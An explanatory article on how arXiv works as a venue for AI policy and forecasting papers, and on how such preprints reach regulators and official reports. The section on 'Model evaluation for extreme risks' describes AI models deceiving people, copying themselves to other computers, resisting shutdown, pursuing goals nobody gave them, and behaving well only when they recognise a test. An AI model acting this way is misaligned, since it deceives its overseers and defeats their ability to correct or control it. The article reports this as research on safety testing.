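# arXiv as a venue for AI governance, policy and forecasting papers

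## What arXiv is and how it decides what to post

arXiv is a free website where researchers make papers public before, or without, peer review. Its name sounds like "archive": the X stands for the Greek letter chi. In peer review, independent experts assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, which can take months. A paper that its authors release without waiting for that assessment is a preprint. Physicists started arXiv in 1991 to share preprints with one another, and it now holds more than three million papers in eight fields, including mathematics, computer science and economics.

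Since the late 2010s, researchers have also used arXiv for papers on how to regulate AI and forecasts of how fast it will progress. These appear alongside the technical machine learning work they discuss, and regulators now receive and cite them. Regulators can infer fairly little from the fact that a paper is on arXiv. Usually, the author had an email address at a known institution or an established researcher vouched for them. A volunteer expert could have stopped the paper if it looked unscholarly or off topic, but nobody has necessarily checked whether its claims are correct.

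### From envelopes to machine learning

Physicists shared preprints on paper long before they had a server. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls that in the 1980s the major institutes mailed out each week's preprints, but only to their friends, because postage cost money. As a graduate student, he would wait in a hallway for a professor to finish with the pile and throw it out.

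As string theory became fashionable, researchers in the field wanted to read new papers without waiting for the mail. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, was emailing the papers' source files to a list of colleagues, and the list had grown unwieldy. At a physics centre in Aspen in the summer of 1991, somebody asked why no one had automated it. By the next day, Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos, had written the scripts for what became arXiv. Cornell University later hosted arXiv for 25 years, until it became an independent nonprofit in July 2026.

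The early users were professionals who knew one another's work, and Sigurðsson says that arXiv "ran on reputational risk". Posting bad papers damaged an author's reputation. That threat works well on people whose careers depend on what other arXiv readers think of them, and presumably less well on everyone else.

Computer scientists adopted arXiv later. They publish their most important papers more often at conferences than in journals. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, a 2023 case study of computer science preprints, cites a count by Sutton and Gong, who found that 23% of papers at the top computer science conferences of 2017 were also on arXiv. The share was much higher in machine learning. At ICML, one of the field's main conferences, authors had posted around half of the published papers before they knew whether they would be accepted.

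Speed is the obvious attraction of arXiv in a fast-moving field, and a preprint's date stamp helps to settle who had an idea first. Visibility is a weaker reason to post. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at ICML and at EC, a conference on economics and computation, partly to learn how often they had come across other people's preprints outside the review process. At ICML the rate was about 11% for preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% for the rest; at EC it was 22% and 18%. So a famous affiliation helps a little, but most experts don't see most preprints. Early posting also has a drawback, because many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers and a public preprint can reveal them. Organisers have therefore argued over whether to allow it.

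### Getting in: endorsement and submission

Suppose an analyst at a think tank has written a paper estimating how many AI models would exceed a legal threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The analyst wants to post the paper on arXiv and has never posted there before.

After registering an account and starting a submission, a first-time submitter needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author. An email address at a known institution used to be enough for many academics, but since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have needed a person to endorse them, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. arXiv suggests that newcomers look for an endorser among the authors they cite, and every abstract page has a link that shows which of the paper's authors can endorse. According to arXiv's support page *How do I become an endorser?*,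 an endorser typically needs two to five papers in the subject area, posted between three months and five years ago. The submitter sends the chosen endorser a six-character code. The endorser enters it on a form with a yes or a no, and arXiv records a no as a negative vote.

Endorsers should know the author or see the manuscript, and should refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but arXiv does not expect them to read the paper closely or verify its results. Most large fields count as a single endorsement domain, though in physics each subcategory is separate. Under the general rule, a machine learning researcher can vouch for a colleague's paper on AI regulation. A lawyer or political scientist who knows no computer scientists will find it harder to get an endorsement, however good the paper.

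To complete the submission, the analyst uploads the files and grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute them. Posting is free. arXiv prefers source files in LaTeX, a typesetting system used by mathematicians and physicists. This is slightly inconvenient for people who write policy reports in a word processor. Authors must disclose any significant use of generative AI and may not list an AI system as an author. Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited how many papers each author may submit, after receiving a record 40,363 in September (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026).

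### Choosing a category

Every paper has one primary category. arXiv's *Category Taxonomy* defines more than a hundred, of which five matter most for governance and forecasting.

| Category | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| cs.CY | Computers and Society | Effects of computers on society, computer ethics, technology and public policy, legal aspects of computing, education |
| cs.AI | Artificial Intelligence | AI in general, except for subfields with their own category, such as machine learning, vision and robotics |
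| cs.LG | Machine Learning | All machine learning research, including robustness, explanation and fairness |
| econ.GN | General Economics | Methodological, applied and empirical economics |
| physics.soc-ph | Physics and Society | Collective behaviour of societies, quantitative study of networks, infrastructure such as energy grids |

Only the definition of cs.CY mentions public policy or law, so an analysis of a regulation or an institution belongs there almost by default. A study of AI's effect on wages or growth could go to econ.GN, and a measurement of trends in model training to cs.LG. physics.soc-ph is narrower and suits work that models society with the quantitative tools of physics. No category is dedicated to forecasting. The definition of cs.GL (General Literature) includes "predictions of future trends" alongside biographies and introductory material, but forecasters can instead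 choose a category by their subject or method.

An author can also cross-list a paper by adding secondary categories to its primary one. For example, "Learning from Learning Machines", by Travis LaCroix and Yoshua Bengio, is cross-listed to cs.AI, cs.LG and a statistics category. It appears in *Authors and titles for January 2020* (2020), arXiv's listing of that month's 149 entries in cs.CY, as does Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's "Regulatory Markets for AI Safety".

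arXiv announces a cross-listed paper in the mailings of each category it belongs to. This is probably the best practical reason to post governance work there. The analyst's paper on compute thresholds can land in front of the people who train the models, who are unlikely to browse a law journal. Moderators can add cross-lists, and can remove those they think inappropriate.

### What moderators check

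Volunteer moderators, who hold the highest degree in their field, review submissions before arXiv posts them. They check that a paper is self-contained, in proper scholarly form, on a subject that arXiv covers and in the right category, and they look for plagiarism and misrepresented data.

Moderators spend very little time on most papers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern, and that new authors get a closer look. Typically the moderator glances at the title and abstract, often knows the people involved, and lets the paper through. Moderators put a smaller fraction on hold because a paper may belong in another category or outside arXiv altogether, contains something odd, or is "completely deranged rubbish".

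Ginsparg calls this "career review" as opposed to peer review. Singh (2025), who interviewed Ginsparg for the research institute Data & Society, explains that an experienced moderator can tell at a glance whether an author has engaged with the field's literature and methods. A paper that claims Einstein was wrong but ignores everything physicists have written on the point fails at once. The method depends on moderators knowing the authors, the subfield and its recurring arguments. It also depends on bad papers being easy to spot. Ginsparg told Singh that language models now produce papers with abstracts that seem reasonable but arguments with "gigantic" gaps, which a reader finds only by trying to follow the logic.

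Neither condition seems to hold reliably for governance papers. These papers come from law, economics, political science and think tanks as well as from computer science, so a computer science moderator is less likely to know who wrote them or the disputes they are joining. A policy argument also has no equation that a specialist can quickly see is wrong.

A moderator would see that the analyst's paper is quantitative research on technology and public policy. The process gives the moderator no reason to recount the models, rerun the code or check whether the analyst has misread the statute. arXiv staff and moderators also do not give authors feedback.

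arXiv moderators can decline a paper for lack of originality, novelty or significance, and they can turn down work that a journal has already accepted. They decide quickly and mostly out of public view. Authors can appeal, but section chairs seldom overrule a moderator on content, and the decision on appeal is final.

How much readers lose without peer review is debatable. Sigurðsson says multiple studies have found that most papers change little during it, but notes that inserting the word "no", which can reverse a conclusion, is also a tiny change. Those studies presumably cover mostly the natural sciences, and there is no strong reason to assume that their result applies to policy analysis.

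### Announcement, versions and publication

If the analyst submits a paper before 14:00 US Eastern time on a Tuesday and no moderator objects, it goes public at 20:00 that day. A paper submitted late on a Friday afternoon goes public on Monday evening. According to arXiv's schedule page, *Availability of submissions*, a paper receives its permanent identifier only when it is announced, so the analyst cannot cite it before then. The identifier contains the year and month of announcement and a running number. It doesn't include the category, so moderators can reclassify a paper later without breaking references to it.

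Once a paper is online, it is almost impossible to remove. Under the rules in *Submission Version Availability*, an author who finds a mistake can post a corrected version, but the old one stays online. Earlier versions also stay online if the paper is withdrawn, which only adds a new version that gives the reason but not the paper's text. arXiv considers removing a paper completely only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

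An arXiv identifier without a version number leads to the newest text. If an agency cites the analyst's first estimate by the bare identifier and the analyst then revises it, anyone who follows the reference will at first see a figure that the agency never used. arXiv also treats a forecaster's annual updates as new versions of the original entry, which may by then be several years old, and does not list them as new papers.

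Authors don't have to publish a paper elsewhere after posting it on arXiv, but many also submit to a journal or conference, and arXiv lets them add the accepted text as a new version. Around 40% of preprints are eventually formally published. Such figures are hard to measure precisely, partly because a paper's title and author list can change before publication. They also depend on where the search starts. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* criticises counts that start from conference programmes, because these miss arXiv papers published elsewhere. It instead starts from the preprints and looks for them in publication databases.

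### Content rules that bear on policy writing

arXiv wants "topical and refereeable scientific contributions", in the words of its *Submission Guidelines*. A paper must be the kind of thing that a referee could assess, even if no referee ever does. Research articles are the main type. *Policies for specific content types* also admits theses, books, conference proceedings, some lecture notes, and comments on other arXiv papers. Among the things it typically excludes are opinion pieces, news items, proposals for future research, workshop summaries, very short work and information about political causes, even causes of special interest to academics. The general moderation rules require a sufficiently neutral tone and tell authors to avoid "extraneous personal or political statements".

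These exclusions cover much of what policy organisations produce, including four-page briefs, open letters, research agendas and workshop reports. But arXiv has a category for technology and public policy, so it cannot mean to exclude all political content, only what is "extraneous". A recommendation that follows from a paper's own evidence is part of the research, but a call to support a bill, added at the end, is not. The analyst's paper is safe if it estimates how many models a threshold would cover and concludes that the threshold is too low. An essay that argues for a lower threshold without new evidence is much more likely to be rejected. Since 31 October 2025, the computer science section has also required proof of peer review before it will post a survey of existing research or a position paper, which argues for a view or a course of action.

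Authors whose work does not fit arXiv can publish it elsewhere. SSRN and SocArXiv host preprints in law and the social sciences, and law reviews publish long legal arguments that openly take a position. Think tanks issue reports under their own name. Any organisation can also post a paper on its own website, where no outsider screens it and no outside archive guarantees that it will stay available.

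## How governance and forecasting papers came to arXiv, 2017 to 2025

In the late 2010s, some researchers who wrote about AI policy chose arXiv over SSRN, law reviews or their own websites. They may have wanted to reach machine learning researchers, whom one early paper surveyed and another advised.

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The average forecast of the 352 who replied was a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their average answer was 122 years. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so a policymaker who quoted either figure alone would make expert opinion sound more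 settled than it was. The authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research group AI Impacts and Yale's political science department. They later published the survey in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) was further from a typical arXiv paper. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They considered how attackers could use AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, for example to automate phishing, crash vehicles or target propaganda. They recommended first that policymakers work closely with technical researchers,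 and second that those researchers let possible misuse influence what they worked on. arXiv posted the document even though its scenarios, recommendations and professional page design make it look like a think tank report.

### Measuring training compute

Other researchers posted measurements to arXiv, which suit it better. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives the training compute of 123 milestone machine learning systems going back to 1952. A system usually qualified if it advanced the state of the art and had more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance, but the team used its own judgement for systems from 2020 onward. The six authors were at universities in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They listed the paper primarily under cs.LG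 and presented it at a neural networks conference later that year.

Developers often leave training compute out of their papers, so the team had to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web version of the paper, describes two methods. The first counts the additions and multiplications directly, which requires enough detail about the model's architecture and training. Without that detail, the second multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the developer achieved. For example, 100 chips, each capable of 10^14 operations a second, perform about 9 × 10^20 operations if they run for ten days at 10% of that speed. The team often had to assume the share, and sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of publication. If the team assumed 10% and the true share was 30%, the estimate would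 be a third of the correct figure. The team expected most of its estimates to be right within a factor of two.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the paper fits lines to different periods and converts their slopes into doubling times.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All (19) | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
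| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale (72) | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale (16) | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

One of the fits for regular-scale systems shows where such a figure comes from. Between 2010 and 2022, compute along the line rises from about 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^22 operations, a factor of 50 million. That takes 25.6 doublings, and 144 months divided by 25.6 is 5.6 months. (The paper's summary of its main results gives the end point as 2 × 10^18, which looks like a slip, since it would imply a doubling time of about a year.)

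An earlier OpenAI analysis, based on 15 systems, had put the doubling time at 3.4 months. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months. A government that wants to regulate models above some level of compute needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

The separate trend for large-scale systems is less certain. The authors first picked these systems out by eye, then set a statistical cut-off to match. Other cut-offs gave doubling times of 10 to 12 months, but the authors thought the apparently slower growth might be noise because there were so few systems. The slower growth does not seem to have lasted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months.

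Sevilla went on to lead Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It still writes papers, but it publishes much of its work on its own website, including a newsletter, the trends dashboard and the short, dated analyses in *Data Insights*. The website suits updates, because arXiv does not list them as new papers. The arXiv paper preserves the method and the 2022 estimates for other researchers to cite and check, but readers have to go to the website for the current growth rate.

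### Tests for dangerous models

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers and regulators need tests for whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They reported no new data. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a few non-profits, and they posted the paper in cs.AI. Shevlane (2023) announced it on Google DeepMind's blog that May.

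"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguishes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do. The paper lists nine such capabilities, including exploiting software vulnerabilities, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons and spreading copies of itself to other computers. Google DeepMind was already working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model tries to get an unwitting person to say a particular word. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do with its abilities, for example whether it resists a shutdown or pursues goals that nobody gave it.

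Alignment is harder to test, because a model may say that it doesn't mind being shut down but act differently when it has a real chance to prevent it. A model that recognises a test may also behave well on purpose. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" therefore suggests a cautious rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. To release such a model, they would need very strong controls and very strong evidence that it behaves as intended.

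The results should inform four sets of decisions:

- **Training:** worrying results from a smaller or partly trained model should lead the developer to delay, pause or change the training run.
- **Deployment:** the developer should decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and should keep testing it afterwards.
- **Transparency:** developers should report results and incidents to regulators, outside researchers and one another.
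- **Security:** a more dangerous model needs stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own behaviour.

Much of this depended on tests that did not yet exist, and the authors acknowledged ways they could fail. A developer might train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer outside them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests.

### A proposal for regulation

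Six weeks later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in cs.CY and proposed what governments should do. Seven of its 24 authors had also worked on the evaluation paper, so an official who finds the same idea in both should not count it as two independent opinions. Neither paper seems to have appeared in a journal.

"Frontier AI Regulation" defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (Developers train foundation models on broad data, and people can adapt them to many tasks.) The authors chose "could" so that rules would apply before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. But a regulator then has to estimate how dangerous a model might be to find out whether the rules cover it. The authors concede that their definition is too imprecise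 for a law. Some of them would have preferred to cover any attempt to push beyond existing capabilities, for instance by using more training compute than any deployed model.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gives three reasons why frontier AI models are hard to regulate. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. For example, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted it on several websites.

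The proposed regime has three parts. First, AI experts, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards with government support. Second, disclosure requirements, audits and whistleblower protection would give regulators more information about what developers are doing. Third, governments would make developers comply with the standards. They could begin with voluntary certification, let a supervisory authority impose fines or, for the highest-risk models, require a licence to deploy and perhaps even to develop them.

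The standards overlap heavily with the evaluation paper. Developers would assess each model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, let outside experts examine it, follow a fixed protocol for how they may release it given the assessed risk, and reassess it as new information comes in. If a developer found severe risks that it could not confidently reduce, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

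### The companies' interest in the rules

Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI company or its research lab as an affiliation, and a ninth did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. An obvious objection is that these companies could benefit from the regulation. A licence costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google or Microsoft, and restrictions on open release mostly hurt competitors that give their models away. Companies that help design their own regulation may also favour requirements they already meet.

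Anderljung and colleagues anticipate part of this, warning that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies and that rules informed by private-sector expertise may favour industry. Their remedies include subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts, waiting periods before officials take jobs in the industry, and detailed input from academia and civil society before governments implement any of the proposals. They also say that self-regulation is unlikely to be enough, which suggests that they are not merely trying to protect the companies.

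These are reasonable replies, but they concern the capture of a future regulator. The paper addresses company employees' influence over its own contents mainly with a disclaimer that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim, or endorsement by an employer. Some such disclaimer was probably unavoidable with 24 authors, but it leaves readers unable to tell which proposals the company employees pushed for or resisted.

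The better defence is that outsiders would have struggled to write a competent proposal alone, because few of them knew how the companies trained and released their largest models. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, warns of regulatory capture by "powerful incumbent companies" in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, its report on workshops it held with CNAS. Yet the workshop organisers enlisted staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. The arguments in *Frontier AI Regulation* may be sound whoever wrote them, but a regulator should probably look for independent support before adopting licensing and limits on open release, the parts that would most help the companies.

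### Why arXiv?

Researchers don't explain in these papers why they used arXiv, but speed and free access are likely reasons. In mid-2023 the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the UK had just published a white paper and a US agency was consulting on AI accountability. A journal's reviewers might not have finished in time for any of these. Free access matters to officials and think tank staff, who often have no journal subscriptions.

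arXiv also makes a paper easy to cite. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) refers to *Frontier AI Regulation* by its permanent arXiv identifier, whereas the same reference list has only ordinary web addresses for a company policy and several think tank reports. CNAS reposted part of the text by Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek (2023) with a note that it was "originally published by Arxiv", as though arXiv were a publisher that had accepted it. The effect is useful for authors, if slightly misleading for readers.

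arXiv reaches the people who train and test models, and it also suits teams drawn from different kinds of institutions because it belongs to none of them. If a group with members at a company, a university and a think tank released its paper only on the company's website, readers would take it for the company's position.

### From forum post to preprint

Many AI safety researchers publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. In 2022 one member urged the others to put their best posts on arXiv as well, arguing that this would bring readers and citations from outside the community and that submission could take less than an hour. A commenter who had prepared evidence summaries for industry and government agreed, because they had almost always excluded work that Google Scholar or a publication repository did not index.

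For some, it took much longer than an hour. One author had spent perhaps 20 hours writing a post about why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents, and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper for cs.CY. A co-author added another 20 to 60. The co-author thought the extra writing, figures and citations had improved the work, but the time they spent on a more scholarly style and on page margins had not.

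The commenters disagreed more sharply about rejections. One researcher had published a web page analysing "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. arXiv rejected a PDF of the page as a "blog post", and later rejected a properly typeset version without explanation. Another researcher posted a long series on AI safety on OSF, a different repository, after arXiv rejected it. A third commenter complained that moderators were hostile to independent researchers without a PhD. But an author with no affiliation reported no such trouble, even with a paper they later considered poorly researched.

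These anecdotes are consistent with the quick checks that moderators make, in which a paper's appearance is bound to have some influence. But they are few and come from people who chose to comment, so they cannot show how often arXiv rejects this kind of work. One author formatted a Word document to resemble a typical LaTeX paper, and arXiv accepted it. Commenters advised copying the layout of a machine learning conference paper, and one suggested cs.CY for conceptual or philosophical work.

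### Official reports and forecasts

Some of the governance documents on arXiv are not ordinary research papers. One is a response to the United Nations' interim report on governing AI, with recommendations on binding norms, transparency and public education. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) includes objections from members of its advisory panel. Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe found its general tone "excessively negative" and considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

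Responses to official consultations don't have to go on arXiv, because they mainly have to reach the agency that asked for them. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for views on AI accountability in 2023, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group put its public comment on the website of the Institute for Advanced Study.

Forecasters face the same choice, and in 2025 two prominent groups decided differently. In March, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, posted *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) on arXiv. The researchers timed human experts on a range of mostly software tasks and then tested AI models on them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long the experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The abstract gives a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which came out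 a month after the paper's first version, so the researchers must have revised the text since. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A working month of about 167 hours is 6.5 doublings from 110 minutes, so at that pace models would reach it in just under four years. The researchers said within five years, if the results carry over to real software work.

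Nguyen and Fithian (2026) later recomputed the horizons with a more flexible statistical model in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also on arXiv. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth may have been easy to achieve, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend.

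"AI 2027" appeared on its own website about two weeks after METR's paper. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* while at OpenAI, wrote it with four others. It is a scenario, told mostly month by month, of how AI companies might build superhuman systems and what governments might do about it. The site also includes the research behind the forecast. Using a website let the authors write for a general audience and add charts that change as the reader scrolls. On arXiv, they would have had to give up those charts and persuade a moderator that a scenario is a scientific contribution.

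## How preprints reach policymakers, 2023 to 2026

People who say that policymakers rely on preprints may be referring to any of three kinds of citation. Academics cite preprints in papers about AI policy. Companies, universities and campaigners cite them in public comments, which government agencies invite on a rule or question. Officials sometimes cite them in their own documents. Only officials' citations show that a preprint got into a government text, and researchers have measured those least.

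### Academic papers

Academics who write about AI and policy now cite arXiv routinely. Web of Science, an index of academic publications, lists 6,252 US papers from 2015 to 2024 with the keywords "AI" and "policy". The share of these papers that cited at least one arXiv preprint rose from 2.78% in 2015 to half in 2023.

| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.78% | 4.84% | 0% |
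| 2018 | 31.36% | 15.83% | 12.5% |
| 2021 | 43.58% | 31.34% | 41.32% |
| 2023 | 50.37% | 40.88% | 44.86% |
| 2024 | 37.78% | 38.43% | 42.23% |

The number of US papers citing arXiv rose from 545 to 580 in 2024, but the total rose much faster, from 1,082 to 1,535. The fall in the share citing arXiv therefore doesn't mean that American researchers lost interest in preprints. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people in many more fields presumably started writing about AI, and most of them cite arXiv less than computer scientists do.

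The search terms are a bigger problem. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its next action. A search for "AI" and "policy" therefore probably returns papers on training robots, which cite arXiv heavily. Between 2017 and 2018 the US total grew by 115 papers, and the number citing arXiv grew by 88. Lawyers and political scientists are unlikely to have changed their citation habits that quickly.

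The text of the published write-up of these counts also doesn't match its tables. The text gives the US share for 2018 as about 10.5%, a third of the figure in the table, and the European share for 2024 as 48.1%, ten percentage points above the table. It gives a European total of 6,615 papers, but the yearly figures add up to 6,079. The tables are safer to quote because their percentages at least match their counts.

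The write-up attributes part of the growth to the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers wanted results quickly. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026), which covers six preprint servers and long-established journals in many fields, casts some doubt on this because it found that growth in preprint citations slowed during the pandemic. At the 2021 peak, nearly one in five journal articles cited a preprint, so the AI papers were well above the norm even if the search inflated their share.

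### Comments to regulators

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. They can also ask for information before proposing anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examines what commenters cite when the subject is AI.

The team searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from the 208 results. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or request, and these came from 10 agencies. Each was strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The team dropped 10,452 that were under two pages long, about 80% of them from individuals, and removed near-identical copies from mass campaigns. The remaining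 2,664 comments therefore represent organised interests better than the general public.

A language model extracted the citations, and the team matched the research articles against several bibliographic databases. They counted an article as a preprint if it had not yet passed peer review on the day the commenter submitted it, even if a journal accepted it later. They checked 180 papers by hand and found that they had classified 169 correctly.

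Preprints made up 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles (41.9%). The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations, but these differences mostly reflected the citing habits of particular organisations. The commenters cited 921 different preprints, about twice each on average. Of those, 401 have since passed peer review, and some of the others were too recent to have had much chance to do so.

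Only about 7% of the 26,540 sources that commenters cited were preprints, and more than half were websites, so the preceding figures overstate how prominent preprints were.

Tran and colleagues say that their 41.9% is almost identical to an earlier finding that preprint citation in "AI policy documents" reached 40% in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable and are close by coincidence. The earlier finding comes from the Web of Science counts, which cover academic papers and exclude government documents. Those counts also give the share of papers that cite any preprint, whereas the comments study gives the share of citations that go to preprints. A paper with one preprint among 80 references would count in full towards the first share, but would add one preprint and 79 other citations to the second.

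### Companies citing their own preprints

Some companies post their own papers without review and then cite them to their regulators, which is an obvious worry. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, businesses cited research by their own staff 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints. For universities the share was 38.5%, or 178 of 462.

Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, against 15.6% for businesses, which contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's discussion that businesses cite their own research most often. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when businesses cite their own research, it is usually unreviewed. The paper describes even this result as exploratory, and 75 citations spread over 40 dockets are too few to overwhelm a regulator.

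Businesses also cited little research of any kind. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles in comments of equal length. Self-citation, counting links to an organisation's own website, was common among all types of commenter, but 38 commenters, 5% of the total, produced 54.8% of it. These 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence would do better to look at who they are than to discount all preprints or industry comments.

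Nobody knows what effect the citations had. A preprint cited in a comment has reached the agency's files, but perhaps no official has read it. Tran and colleagues didn't examine why commenters cited a paper, and many of the dockets have not produced a regulation to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite comments partly to show a court that they read them.

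### One preprint's route into an official report

The International AI Safety Report is the best government-commissioned text in which to look for citations of preprints. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel, and the UK government publishes it. The report summarises research for policymakers but recommends no policies. It doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government, and a preprint cited in it may never be cited in a law.

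The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), contains a route that is short enough to follow:

1. In November 2024, Glazer and colleagues posted a paper on arXiv introducing FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics run by Epoch AI.
2. The report's writers finished their text on 5 December.
3. OpenAI then announced early results for its o3 model, which did much better than earlier models on several difficult tests, including FrontierMath.
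4. Before the report came out in January 2025, Bengio added a note about o3. Its chart plots models' scores on four tests and lists Glazer and colleagues' paper among its sources.

According to the note, the pace of AI progress "may remain high or even accelerate", and policymakers should read the report's risk assessments with that in mind. The paper reached policymakers in less than three months, and few journals could have reviewed it that quickly.

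Peer reviewers could have checked whether FrontierMath was a sensible test, but they could not have settled the most important question, whether o3's score on it was accurate. That score, the weakest evidence in the chart, came from an OpenAI announcement, and the company had not released the model. Bengio noted that there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

The report's writers also hardly needed arXiv to find the paper, since Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI had co-written it and were members of the report's writing group. arXiv gave the group a stable text to cite, but Besiroglu and Ho could have shared the findings themselves.

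This seems to be common. Ho was in the writing group again for the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its informal reviewers included Jaime Sevilla, Miles Brundage and Markus Anderljung, whose names come first on the papers on compute trends, malicious use and frontier regulation. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, found a similar pattern in 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations between 2015 and 2023, with a small group of scientists who often wrote papers together dominating. Connections may get a paper cited, or good researchers may attract both citations and invitations. Either way, an equally good paper posted on arXiv by a newcomer is unlikely to get the same reception.

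Similar wording is weak evidence that a policy document drew on a preprint unless a reference or a person connects the two. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued in November 2023, identified particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, four months after "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared. The diplomats may have read the paper, or they may have picked up a word that was already in circulation. The 2026 report's list of key developments includes a closer match, the claim that AI agents can reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR introduced this kind of measurement in its preprint on time horizons and is very likely the source. But the claim has no reference, so an official who repeats it will probably not know where it came from.

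### Official reports on arXiv

Some government reports are also posted on arXiv by their writers. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared there on 24 February 2026, in cs.CY, with its UK government series number and 92 listed authors. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (second key update), which covers technical safeguards and risk management, had appeared the same way three months earlier.

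These reports get more scrutiny than most journal articles. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists read the early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to representatives of companies and civil society. But the writers decide which feedback to accept, while a journal's editor can refuse to publish until the authors fix a problem.

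A document on arXiv might be one person's first draft or a report that nominees of 30 governments have read. In a tally of preprints cited in public comments, both would probably be counted the same way.

### What the citation databases miss

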